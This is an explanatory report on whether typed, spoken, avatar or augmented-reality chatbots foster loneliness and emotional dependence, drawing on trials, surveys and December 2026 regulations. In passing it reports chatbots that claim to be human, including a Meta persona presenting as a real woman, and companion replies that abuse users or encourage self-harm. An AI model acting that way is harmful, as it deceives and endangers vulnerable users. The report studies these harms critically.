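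### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave each a ChatGPT account, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. The 981 people who finished the study each earned $100.

One group of participants could only type to ChatGPT. Two other groups spoke with it through Advanced Voice Mode, each group hearing a different personality. The "engaging" voice had instructions to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, and the "neutral" voice had instructions to stay formal and emotionally restrained. A third of each group received personal topics, such as a treasured memory, a third received practical ones, such as how to budget, and a third could talk about anything. That made nine groups of about 109 people each.

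The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire, averaging each person's answers.

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling socially isolated | 1 to 4 | Before the study |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Before the study |
| Emotional dependence | Intense longing, loss of autonomy, self-deception, negative feelings | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
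| Problematic use | Preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less with other people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

### A difference that disappeared

In their first analysis, from March 2025, the researchers compared text with voice while holding the time people spent with ChatGPT constant. Both voice groups were less emotionally dependent than the text group, by 0.07 and 0.11 points on the five-point scale. They were also slightly less lonely and reported less problematic use. Among people who used ChatGPT for a long time each day, however, those who used the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who used text.

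These differences are small. The dependence questionnaire has nine questions, so a difference of 0.11 points is equivalent to each person in one group answering one question one step lower.

Fang and colleagues later revised the paper, and the new abstract reports no significant effects of text, voice or type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. In every group, participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes.

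There is good reason to prefer the revised result. Holding a variable constant can make a comparison fairer, but it can bias the comparison if the treatment affects that variable. Voice may well affect how long people talk. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the largest share came from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose half the people in each group are lonely, and lonely people score 3.0 on dependence and the others score 1.5, whether they type or talk. Suppose also that voice makes everyone stay five minutes longer.

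| | Minutes a day by text | Minutes a day by voice | Dependence in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 10 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Other people | 5 | 10 | 1.5 |

The text and voice groups both average 2.25 on dependence, so voice has no effect on it. But a researcher who looks only at people who use the chatbot for ten minutes a day is comparing lonely people who type with people who talk and aren't lonely. Voice then seems to lower dependence by 1.5 points.

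Holding time constant can also hide harm. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking longer, and longer conversations make them dependent, that dependence is an effect of the voice, but a comparison at equal times leaves it out. A company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know the total effect, including any that comes from extra use.

The researchers also had trouble measuring how long people spent in text chats. They counted the time between two messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. Someone who spent two minutes reading and composing before each of ten messages would have used ChatGPT for twenty minutes, but the formula would record about three. The companion report acknowledges that this may underestimate time spent in text. If so, for the same recorded time, people who typed had used ChatGPT for longer than people who talked, which would make text look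 worse in the March analysis.

The companion report also contradicts itself about the adjustment. In one sentence, it says both that voice users did better when the researchers controlled for usage time and that the difference largely went away when they did.

The revised result doesn't show that text and voice are equivalent, though. With about 327 people in each of its three groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between any two groups, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's earlier scores. It could easily have missed a difference as small as the one between political videos and their transcripts.

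### Why the trial might have missed an effect

The text and voice groups differed in more than the channel. Only the voice versions were given an "engaging" or "neutral" personality, so neither had a matching text version. The researchers also used a language model to look for emotional language in the conversations, and found more of it in ChatGPT's typed replies than in those of either voice. If warm wording makes people attached, the warmer text could have cancelled out an effect of hearing a voice. A cleaner trial would give the same two personalities to both text and voice.

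Participants in the voice groups could also type to ChatGPT because the researchers had no way to switch text off, which would make the groups more alike. Participants also couldn't choose ChatGPT's voice. They got either Ember, which sounds like a man, or Sol, which sounds like a woman. Someone who disliked Sol might have become fond of a voice they had picked themselves.

The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and if hearing it made them attached in the first few days, their starting scores would already include that effect. The first analysis found that people with high initial dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text, but the voice may have partly caused that initial dependence.

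People in the voice groups counted as having finished only if they had at least ten voice conversations. Someone who found talking to ChatGPT awkward and went back to typing could therefore drop out of the results. This couldn't happen in the text group, which had no voice mode. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people, so the number of dropouts probably didn't vary much between groups, but the kind of person who dropped out may have.

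### People who want emotional conversations choose voice

On the ordinary ChatGPT service, voice conversations were much more emotional than text ones. Researchers used a language model to check 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 for signs such as users seeking comfort or ChatGPT calling them by pet names. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text.

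In the trial, where people could not choose between text and voice, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which would explain the difference on the ordinary service. On that service, conversations were slightly less emotional with ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which processed and produced speech directly, than with the older voice mode, which read a text model's answers aloud. This fits the researchers' explanation, because if more expressive speech drew out people's feelings, the newer mode should have led to more emotion. The researchers note that people may not have got used to the newer mode yet.

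Choice may not be the whole explanation, because most participants in the trial had set topics, which limited how much using text or voice could affect their conversations. Among those who could talk about anything, people with the engaging voice were significantly more likely to make small talk. They had not chosen that voice, so it seems to have changed what they used ChatGPT for, though it did not detectably change their dependence or loneliness.

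Data from a chatbot company can therefore mislead about both voice and text. Emotional conversations in voice mode do not show that voice makes people emotional. If text users seem less attached, it may be because many of them only want help with practical tasks, such as making a spreadsheet.

### A few very attached users

The companion report also compares heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. Heavy users were those among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study. The survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority in either group felt this way.

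Emotional signs were spread more unevenly among about 6,000 heavy users. Most almost never showed a given sign, but for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs stayed about as frequent or became less frequent for most users, and became more frequent for a few. Some decline was likely because the researchers picked people on days when they were using the chatbot unusually heavily. All of these users used voice, so the comparison can't show whether text produces similar extremes.

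In the trial, the people who used ChatGPT most also became more emotionally dependent and socialised less. But the correlation between total time using ChatGPT and change in socialising was only −0.22, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change. People may also use ChatGPT more because they are socialising less, for example after a best friend moves abroad. In its summary of the research, OpenAI reports that people who attach strongly in other relationships, and those who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their lives, were more likely to have bad outcomes. It cautions that these links do not establish causation.

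The trial was too small to compare text with voice for the people most at risk. The most at-risk tenth of its 981 participants would be about 98 people, or about 33 for each form of conversation. With groups that small, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of them only if the difference were at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

### What surveys of companion users add

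People who already use chatbots for companionship report much stronger bonds than most people in the trial, who did little more than the required five minutes a day. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Marita Skjuve and colleagues on Replika, an AI companion app. Many users saw it as a source of friendship and emotional support, and some became strongly dependent and found it hard to stop. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied emotional harm among Replika users, who described intense loss when the company changed the product or ended the relationship.

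It is harder to say whether such bonds make people worse off. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes research by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. People who chatted more often and shared more personal information reported lower well-being. But unhappy people may be more likely to look for an AI companion. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else to talk to.

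Surveying the same people more than once can show which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this with Character.AI users and found that continued companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. A third cause could still explain this, such as worsening depression that leads someone to avoid friends and then feel worse. The researchers also changed one of their main questions between surveys, first asking people to choose a single main purpose for using the chatbots and later asking them to rate companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately. Someone who first chose "entertainment" and later gave companionship a high rating may not have changed.

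People who are attached to a chatbot aren't always unhappy. Auren Liu and colleagues identified a group of "satisfied dependents" who were less lonely but had more signs of problematic use (*Irresponsible Counselors* also reports their findings). A company that measured only loneliness would count this group as a success.

*CoMPASS* (2026) describes similarly mixed findings. Several studies link companion use to greater loneliness, while two others found that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The paper also describes a study that sorted 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 Replika users into six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. The study is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but counting harmful excerpts doesn't show how common harm is among all users. None of these findings show whether text contributes to attachment.

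### Feeling close to an AI that seems human

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions, but only when labelled as human* (2026), Tobias Kleinert and colleagues had people exchange written answers to questions with a partner. When the questions were personal and people believed their partner was human, they felt closer to an AI than to real people. The researchers link this to the AI revealing more about itself. People felt less close when they knew their partner was an AI.

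Both the AI and the humans communicated in writing, so missing nonverbal cues can't explain why the AI did better. But text made it easy to present the AI as a person, as in the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

These experiments are more relevant to scams than to ordinary companion apps, whose users mostly know they are talking to a chatbot. They also measure closeness after a short acquaintance, and someone may feel very close to a partner after an hour of personal questions but not miss them the next day.

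### Missing cues, warmth, availability and memory

If missing cues were a major cause of attachment to chatbots, adding a voice should weaken it. The trial found no significant sign that it did. But a chatbot's voice has no bored or irritated person behind it, so it may leave a user's idealised picture of the chatbot intact. Hearing a voice could still weaken an attachment between two people.

Researchers can test warmth more easily, because they can change a chatbot's personality without changing the channel. In the trial, the engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but it did not clearly make users more emotional, and outcomes did not differ significantly between the two voices. The few lines of instructions that set each personality may have been too weak a change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025),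 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues altered a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so making a chatbot warmer does not always increase attachment. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological and social health.

Research on self-disclosure suggests that confiding might also cause attachment. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, people expressed dependence after telling a chatbot about their problems and receiving support. But in the OpenAI and MIT trial, assigning people personal topics had no significant effect on dependence. In the March analysis, people assigned those topics were less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Perhaps answering a set question about a treasured memory is too different from turning to a chatbot after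 a row with your sister.

The trial can't separate the effects of constant availability and memory, because every group had both. Participants could use ChatGPT as often as they liked, within generous limits, and it could remember things about them in both text and voice. Researchers could test availability by turning off the chatbot at night for half of the participants, and memory by making it forget each conversation. The companion report suggests a related experiment, in which some people would have to personalise the chatbot and others would be unable to.

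Some evidence about memory and personality comes from changes that companies made to chatbots for other reasons. *CoMPASS* describes a study of an online community for people with AI partners, some of whom grieved when a new version of the model replaced the old one. They could still type to a chatbot at any hour, but they missed a particular partner, with its own way of writing and perhaps its memory of their time together. Text may make such a bond possible without being what people are attached to.

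Daily typed conversation doesn't seem to be enough to make most people dependent on a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a text-based AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

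With about 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. But it included a comparison group that did not use AI, which the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. Its results also suggest why people respond so differently to the same chatbot. Those who wanted social connection were more likely to see the companion as humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported greater effects on their other relationships. The experiment did not randomly assign people's desire for connection, so this link may have other causes.

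Both trials mostly studied people who had agreed to use a chatbot for research, while the surveys concern people who went looking for a companion. Text may have little effect on the first group and a large effect on the second. To find out, researchers could recruit people who already type to an AI companion and offer a random half of them a voice with the same personality and memories. They could then compare everyone who was offered the voice, whether or not they used it, with everyone who wasn't. Forcing people to give up text would be a stronger test, but it could cause the same distress that Replika users described when the company changed their companions.

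## What changes when a chatbot gets a voice or a face

A company can give a typed chatbot a voice, let the user interrupt it, show a face that reacts, or make a figure appear to sit in the user's room. Each addition supplies different cues, so the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the others.

### What each addition supplies

A voice adds tone, pace and apparent emotion, so a user can hear whether "I'm glad you told me" is tender or merely polite instead of having to guess from the text.

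How much a chatbot can do with a user's voice depends on its design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs. The original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote a reply, and the third read it aloud. The second model received only a transcript, so it could not respond to a tremble in the user's voice. Advanced Voice Mode, which the OpenAI and MIT trial used, handled sound within a single model. But it waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a pause to think for the end of the user's turn.

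GPT-Live, launched in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, the model speaks, stays quiet, interrupts or calls on another system. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and the user can interrupt its answers. It passes harder questions to a text model and keeps chatting until the result arrives. This should remove many of the long pauses that made earlier AI callers easy to recognise.

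Live speech can also restore some of the thinking time users have in text by interrupting them less. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-learning company Speak cut interruptions of learners by almost 80% compared with turn-based systems.

An avatar gives a chatbot a gaze, facial expressions and an appearance. In November 2026, Meta announced voice and expressive avatars for Muse, its personal AI agent, in *Give Your Muse a Voice*. Users can choose from hundreds of voices, and the avatar's expression changes to match the conversation, according to Gangwar's *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (2026). An avatar can seem to look at users even when the system has no camera, so they may wrongly feel watched.

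Augmented reality overlays a digital figure on the user's view of the room, often through a phone's camera, so a companion can appear on the user's sofa. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) mentions a related device from the hardware company Razer, a companion that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram on a desk.

### Two opposite predictions

If people idealise a partner by imagining what they don't know, a voice or a face should leave them less to imagine. Suppose Priya has typed to a companion chatbot called Sam for months and has come to imagine a low, dry voice, but an update gives Sam a bright, eager one. Priya has learned nothing new about how Sam will treat her, but the Sam she imagined is now harder to believe in. Something similar may have happened in Walther's photograph study, where seeing real faces hurt long-standing teams.

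The opposite prediction is that human-like cues make a chatbot seem to have a mind, which makes it easier for people to bond with it. A voice that slows down over a sad sentence sounds as though the speaker feels the sadness. On this view, Priya might be disappointed for a day and then find that Sam seems more alive than before.

Both could be true of the same person, because a voice could make Sam seem more like a person but less like an ideal one. The balance may also change over time. Photographs helped the short-lived teams in Walther's study, so a ten-minute test is more likely to detect the benefit of a face than any later disappointment.

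A chatbot doesn't need a voice to seem human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy (an apparent understanding of what someone thinks and feels) predicted both how human-like a model seemed and how close people felt to it. Competence predicted closeness but not human-likeness. If these findings extend to speech, a voice that sounds warm should make a chatbot seem more human-like than one that sounds clever.

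How human-like a chatbot seems also depends a lot on the user. In the companion experiment by Guingrich and Graziano, a statistical model with 20 predictors accounted for 75% of the variation in how human-like people found a text-only chatbot. The predictors included wanting social connection and believing that AI has agency or consciousness. The predictors were selected because they fitted the data, which tends to inflate such figures. Still, adding a voice may make little difference to people who already perceive a mind in the chatbot's text.

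People can also become attached to a robot that doesn't use words. Hamada and Gu describe a Japanese temple whose head priest held memorial services for nearly 900 AIBO robot dogs that were beyond repair.

### Hearing a mind in the voice

In 2016, Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley ran four experiments in which people read a passage or heard it spoken, then judged whether a person or a computer had created it. Listeners were more likely than readers to say a person had. Watching someone perform the passage in a subtitled video without sound did not have this effect. Speech also made no difference when the voice lacked natural variation in pace and intonation.

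This supports the idea that a voice conveys a mind, and that a face alone does not. It also suggests that older synthetic voices may have had little effect because many of them were flat. But the participants, unlike someone who opens ChatGPT, did not know who had written the words, so the result applies more directly to a chatbot that hides what it is than to an openly artificial companion.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It* describes experiments with human speakers, some of whom explained their choice of candidate in the 2016 US presidential election. People who heard the speaker and people who watched a video rated the speaker's human qualities similarly, so the picture added little to the voice. The results were less consistent when the audience already agreed with the speaker. Most companion chatbots often agree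 with their users, so a voice may humanize them less than it humanizes a political opponent.

A voice may also make answers more believable. In 2024, Michelle Cohn and colleagues gave more than 2,000 Americans answers from a simulated language model. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them read aloud. Those who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate, although the voice added no evidence. Nobody heard the voice without seeing the text, so the experiment does not show what happens when a voice replaces text.

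Human-like cues can backfire too. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of research on human-like design, reports that a language model can seem more credible when it calls itself "I" and uses emotional language. But these cues also raise expectations, so people may be angrier when the system fails. A voice that makes listening sounds at the right moments probably raises expectations further. If it then forgets the name of the user's daughter, the mistake may hurt more than it would in a text chat.

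Some people may prefer to type to an AI, and MSI cautions that making a chatbot sound more human may not always be wise. Typing also keeps people nearby from overhearing something embarrassing. But a preference for typing doesn't show that speaking would make someone less attached. A person who types about their debts might still enjoy hearing a friendly voice at other times.

### A face in front of the user, or in the room

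Reactions to a speaking avatar varied widely in a small virtual-reality experiment. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) had 21 people choose apps in a simulated store with help from an AI assistant. Each person used the assistant both as a chat panel and as a human-like figure that spoke, gestured and moved its lips. Both versions used the same language model.

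Some participants found the figure natural and engaging, while one "hated having someone stare" at them. Others disliked its fixed speaking pace or missed having a transcript. They valued the chat panel because it let them reread and check an answer. The interviews were about privacy policies, so they provide little evidence about friendship. But they suggest that strong positive and negative reactions to a face could cancel out in an average.

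A study in *Psychology & Marketing* found larger effects for augmented reality. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. In the first, 167 university students read about a chatbot with either high or low emotional intelligence. The high version used empathetic language and emoticons. Students who read about it reported better psychological well-being, such as a more positive mood, but worse social well-being, meaning their connection to people around them. A feeling of closeness to the chatbot statistically explained both results.

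The second experiment assigned 350 students to one of four groups, which varied in whether the chatbot had high or low emotional intelligence and whether it used text or augmented reality. Students in the augmented-reality groups watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them. When the chatbot was emotionally intelligent, augmented reality increased closeness as well as the psychological benefit and the social cost.

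None of these students used a companion, though. As Petrova explains in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (2026), they imagined being lonely and rated how they expected to feel afterwards. The "decline" in their social lives was a difference between groups in these expectations, not an actual drop in how many friends they saw.

People can misjudge how a channel will affect them. In the experiments on requests, people greatly underestimated how much more effective asking in person is than asking by email. The students may likewise have reported the common belief that immersive technology feels wonderful and keeps people indoors. The study is better evidence that people find the idea of a companion in the room compelling than that such a companion isolates them.

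### Choosing a partner instead of imagining one

A stranger's real voice may disappoint someone who has imagined a different one. A chatbot's voice is much less likely to disappoint if the user can try out voices first. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new voice has a one in twenty chance of truly appealing to a given person.

| Voices the person tries | Chance of finding at least one appealing voice |
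|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 37% |
| 50 | 92% |

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the researchers assigned one of two voices to each participant who talked to ChatGPT aloud. ChatGPT now offers nine voices, and a Muse user could try fifty. A trial that assigns voices may therefore underestimate how attached people become to a voice they choose.

Choosing a chatbot's voice can have a similar result to idealising it. Priya's imagined Sam had no unpleasant features because she had supplied every feature herself. If she picks Sam's voice from a long list, it won't have anything unpleasant about it either, and she no longer has to worry that the real voice will contradict the imagined one. She can still idealise what the voice doesn't settle, such as whether Sam understands her.

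People's voices also reveal things they would rather hide. In the bird survey example, Nadia would have thought Tom less patient if she had heard him sigh. A chatbot's voice includes a sigh only if the model generates one, and developers who use GPT-Live can shape the voice's tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions. Adding such a voice gives the user more cues, but not the kind that usually corrects a flattering impression.

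Muse users can also name their agent, create its avatar and customise how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Grok, xAI's chatbot, has offered voice personalities that include "therapist" and "sexy", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In Whitty's account of romance scams, the scammer has to present a profile that matches the victim's ideal partner, whereas a companion app can let its users specify that ideal. Hamada and Gu mention a woman in Japan who reportedly held a wedding ceremony in 2025 with a persona she had created on ChatGPT.

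A company that chooses a chatbot's character can misjudge what people want. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* describes Ani, an animated girl designed to flirt while jazzy music plays, and the reviewer had never felt so uncomfortable. Businesses may also choose a face for other reasons, such as matching their brand. MediaPost's *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (2026) reports that Google offers companies a "live avatar" for this purpose.

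Brandt and Wang tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot when they create its picture. They randomly divided 162 participants into three groups. One group had no avatar, another picked one of seven cartoon animals, and the last described an animal, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, for an image generator to draw. The pictures did not move or speak during the ten-minute typed chat that followed.

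People who created an avatar rated their rapport with the chatbot at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who picked a ready-made one. Brandt and Wang conclude that creating the avatar strengthened the relationship, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no avatar. The ready-made animal avatars may instead have reduced rapport, and people who picked one were more likely to talk about the AI system itself.

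Rapport was also the only one of seven outcomes on which the three groups differed significantly (p = 0.013). Even if avatars made no difference, the chance of at least one result this strong among the seven could be as high as 9%. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that people bond with a character they have made, and no support to the idea that any picture is better than none.

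The same experiment also varied whether the chatbot adapted its writing style to the user. For half of the participants, software analysed the small words in their last five messages, such as pronouns and prepositions, and prompted the chatbot to match their style. The other half had a chatbot whose style stayed the same. People found the unchanging chatbot more satisfying and more human-like, and even rated it as more adaptive, at 4.14 against 3.74 out of 5. Brandt and Wang call this the Adaptation Paradox, and suggest that the shifts in style made the other chatbot seem incoherent.

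The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because on average the two chatbots matched their users' style about equally well. The adaptive one mainly kept its match steady, while the other's style moved away from its users' over time. The language model was also small, and the software may have given it clumsy instructions. Still, if users want a consistent character, the finding matters more for speech than for text. Users can easily miss a change in pronouns, but a companion that sounds brisk in the morning and husky at night because its user does might seem either empathetic or false.

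A bond with a particular voice also depends on the company keeping that voice. OpenAI remastered all nine ChatGPT voices for GPT-Live. Hamada and Gu describe research on two earlier product changes, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and the launch of GPT-5. The research analysed 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants, and found that people expressed more loss and more often demanded the old version back after the changes. Neither change was to a voice, but someone who has spent an hour choosing Sam's voice would probably notice if it changed.

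### After the first ten minutes

Very little of this evidence comes from long-term use of chatbots with a voice or a face. OpenAI found that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode, but the conversations lasted only five to ten minutes. GPT-Live also used a newer model for harder questions, so some people may have preferred it for its answers rather than its timing. The four-week OpenAI and MIT trial found no significant difference between text and voice in attachment or loneliness, but it tested a voice mode that could not listen while it spoke.

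OpenAI also tested GPT-Live for risks that included emotional reliance, partly with computer-generated audio, and reports that it did about as well as the older mode or better in nearly every area. Such tests can show how a model answers someone who seems too reliant on it, but not how many people become reliant after a year of conversations. OpenAI says it is monitoring this among real users, but because those users chose voice, it is hard to tell how much of any reliance the voice caused.

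Hamada and Gu have built Deskmate, a program that could help researchers study the effects of giving a chatbot a face. It takes the audio from a commercial voice chatbot and uses its loudness and other simple features to move an avatar's mouth and change its expression. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one, or one that moves with the speech, while the same service answers all of them. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of movement from that of appearance.

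Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether the avatar affects anyone. The avatar also responds only to the chatbot's audio, so it can't nod at something the user says, as an avatar built into the service could. If people talk differently to a face, the chatbot will also answer differently, so a test would measure the combined effect of the face and the changed conversation, which is what a company would want to know before adding an avatar.

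Such an experiment would need to run for months and measure attachment repeatedly. If faces work as photographs did in Walther's teams, then compared with the text-only group, the avatar group would feel closer to the chatbot in the first week and less close later. A one-week study would find only the early effect.

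## Safeguards for AI products with a voice or a face

By December 2026, California, New York, the European Union and China all had rules for chatbots that behave like companions or people, without having waited for months-long experiments on voices and faces. Most of these rules treat spoken and typed chatbots alike, but a safeguard that works on a screen may not help someone who is only listening.

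### The law in December 2026

| Law | Main duties | Voice and avatars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Disclose the AI if users could be misled; remind known minors to take breaks | Same rules, but an exemption for some smart speakers | In force |
| California, SB 1119 | For minors: time limits, no claims of feeling, risk assessments, audits | Same rules | Main duties start 1 July 2027 |
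| New York, 2025 law | Tell all users they are not talking to a human | Notice can be spoken or written | In force |
| New York, 2026 law | No "unsafe" companion features for minors | Same rules for "writing or sound" | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Extra limits on reading emotions from a voice or face | In force since February 2025 |
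| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI; mark synthetic content | Guidelines call for spoken disclosure | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Safety assessments for emotionally interactive services | Separate draft rules for avatars | In force since 15 July 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts stand-alone smart speakers unless they sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke an emotional response in the user. A speaker could therefore lose its exemption if an update gives it a memory and a warmer voice.

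California's newer law, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), replaces the earlier rules for minors. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections, so the law can also restrict adults.

New York's notice rule, *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), protects users of any age. Breaking it can cost a company up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The state's second law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), bans twelve kinds of feature for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. This law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, except for narrow uses such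 as customer service. Courts could also order a company to shut down its chatbot, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that distort people's behaviour through deception or deliberate manipulation, or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty, if significant harm is likely. It also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. In other settings, Article 50 requires anyone who uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act counts only inferences from biometric data as emotion recognition, so both rules cover software that infers sadness from a user's voice but not from typed words.

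China's measures took effect in July (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction while imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The December 2025 draft also required services to ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes separate draft rules for "digital virtual humans", so avatars may come under a different law.

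### Telling people aloud

A text chatbot can keep a label on the screen throughout a conversation saying that it is an AI, but a spoken disclosure lasts two seconds, and anyone who joins the call later misses it.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend that voice services open with an explicit spoken statement that the user is talking to an AI. They also recommend repeating it where appropriate in longer conversations, especially after an interruption or when the AI changes its role. A distinctive tone alone is not enough. The AI Act waives disclosure when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, but under the guidelines this exemption does not cover realistic voices and avatars in virtual or augmented reality.

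New York lets companies give the notice "either verbally or in writing". A voice companion could therefore show it only on screen, where a user whose phone is in a pocket won't see it, although a court might not consider that "clear and conspicuous".

The European guidelines also require a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. An opening label does little good if the chatbot later claims to be human. The human personas Gressel and colleagues tested would have broken this disclosure rule, as would "Big sis Billie", the Meta chatbot that claimed to be a real woman.

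Scammers will ignore any such duty. The guidelines also exempt AI-written replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main person in the conversation. That exemption suits an honest customer service department, but it means a label on AI systems would not reveal a scam worker who pastes in messages from ChatGPT.

### What a label changes

Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Some messages had a label saying an AI wrote them, some had a label saying a human did, and the rest had no label. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their views, on how accurate they thought the message was, or on whether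 they intended to share it.

Other experiments have found that people are more sceptical of AI sources than human ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI rather than a human had written them, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. An AI label may reduce persuasion more when it replaces an expert's name, which gives readers a reason to trust the message, than when it is added to an anonymous leaflet.

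These experiments used written messages. Chaiken and Eagly's work suggests that listeners rely more than readers on what they think of the speaker, so a label might matter more in speech. For the same reason, a likeable voice could outweigh the label, and only an experiment that includes both can show which effect is stronger.

Labels are more likely to limit closeness. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people felt less close to a partner they knew was an AI. Telling users at the start that they are talking to an AI may therefore prevent an attachment that depends on believing it is human, even if the AI's arguments remain just as persuasive.

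### Reminders and time limits

Most users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores argues that people know this but come to treat the AI like a human anyway, and that repeated reminders interrupt the process. But the reminders give these users no new information, so if the interruption is what helps, an unrelated message might work as well.

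No published trial seems to have tested reminders or enforced breaks in companion apps. Researchers could randomly assign users to a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, an unrelated interruption or neither, and measure attachment over several months. In a voice app, they should also compare written reminders with spoken ones, delivered either in the companion's own voice or in a different one. The companion's voice may sound modest or sad when it says it isn't human, which could make it more endearing.

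Whether a time limit has any effect depends on how people spread out their use. The table shows what three safeguards would do for three invented users. California's current law and New York's notice rule use three-hour intervals. SB 1119 sets the two limits as defaults for minors, and only a parent can change them.

| Use in one day | Reminder every three hours | One-hour limit per session | Two-hour limit per day |
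|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours without a break | One reminder | Ends the session after an hour | Ends use after two hours |
| Eight half-hour sessions | None | No effect | Ends use after the fourth session |
| One 90-minute session | None | Ends the session after an hour | No effect |

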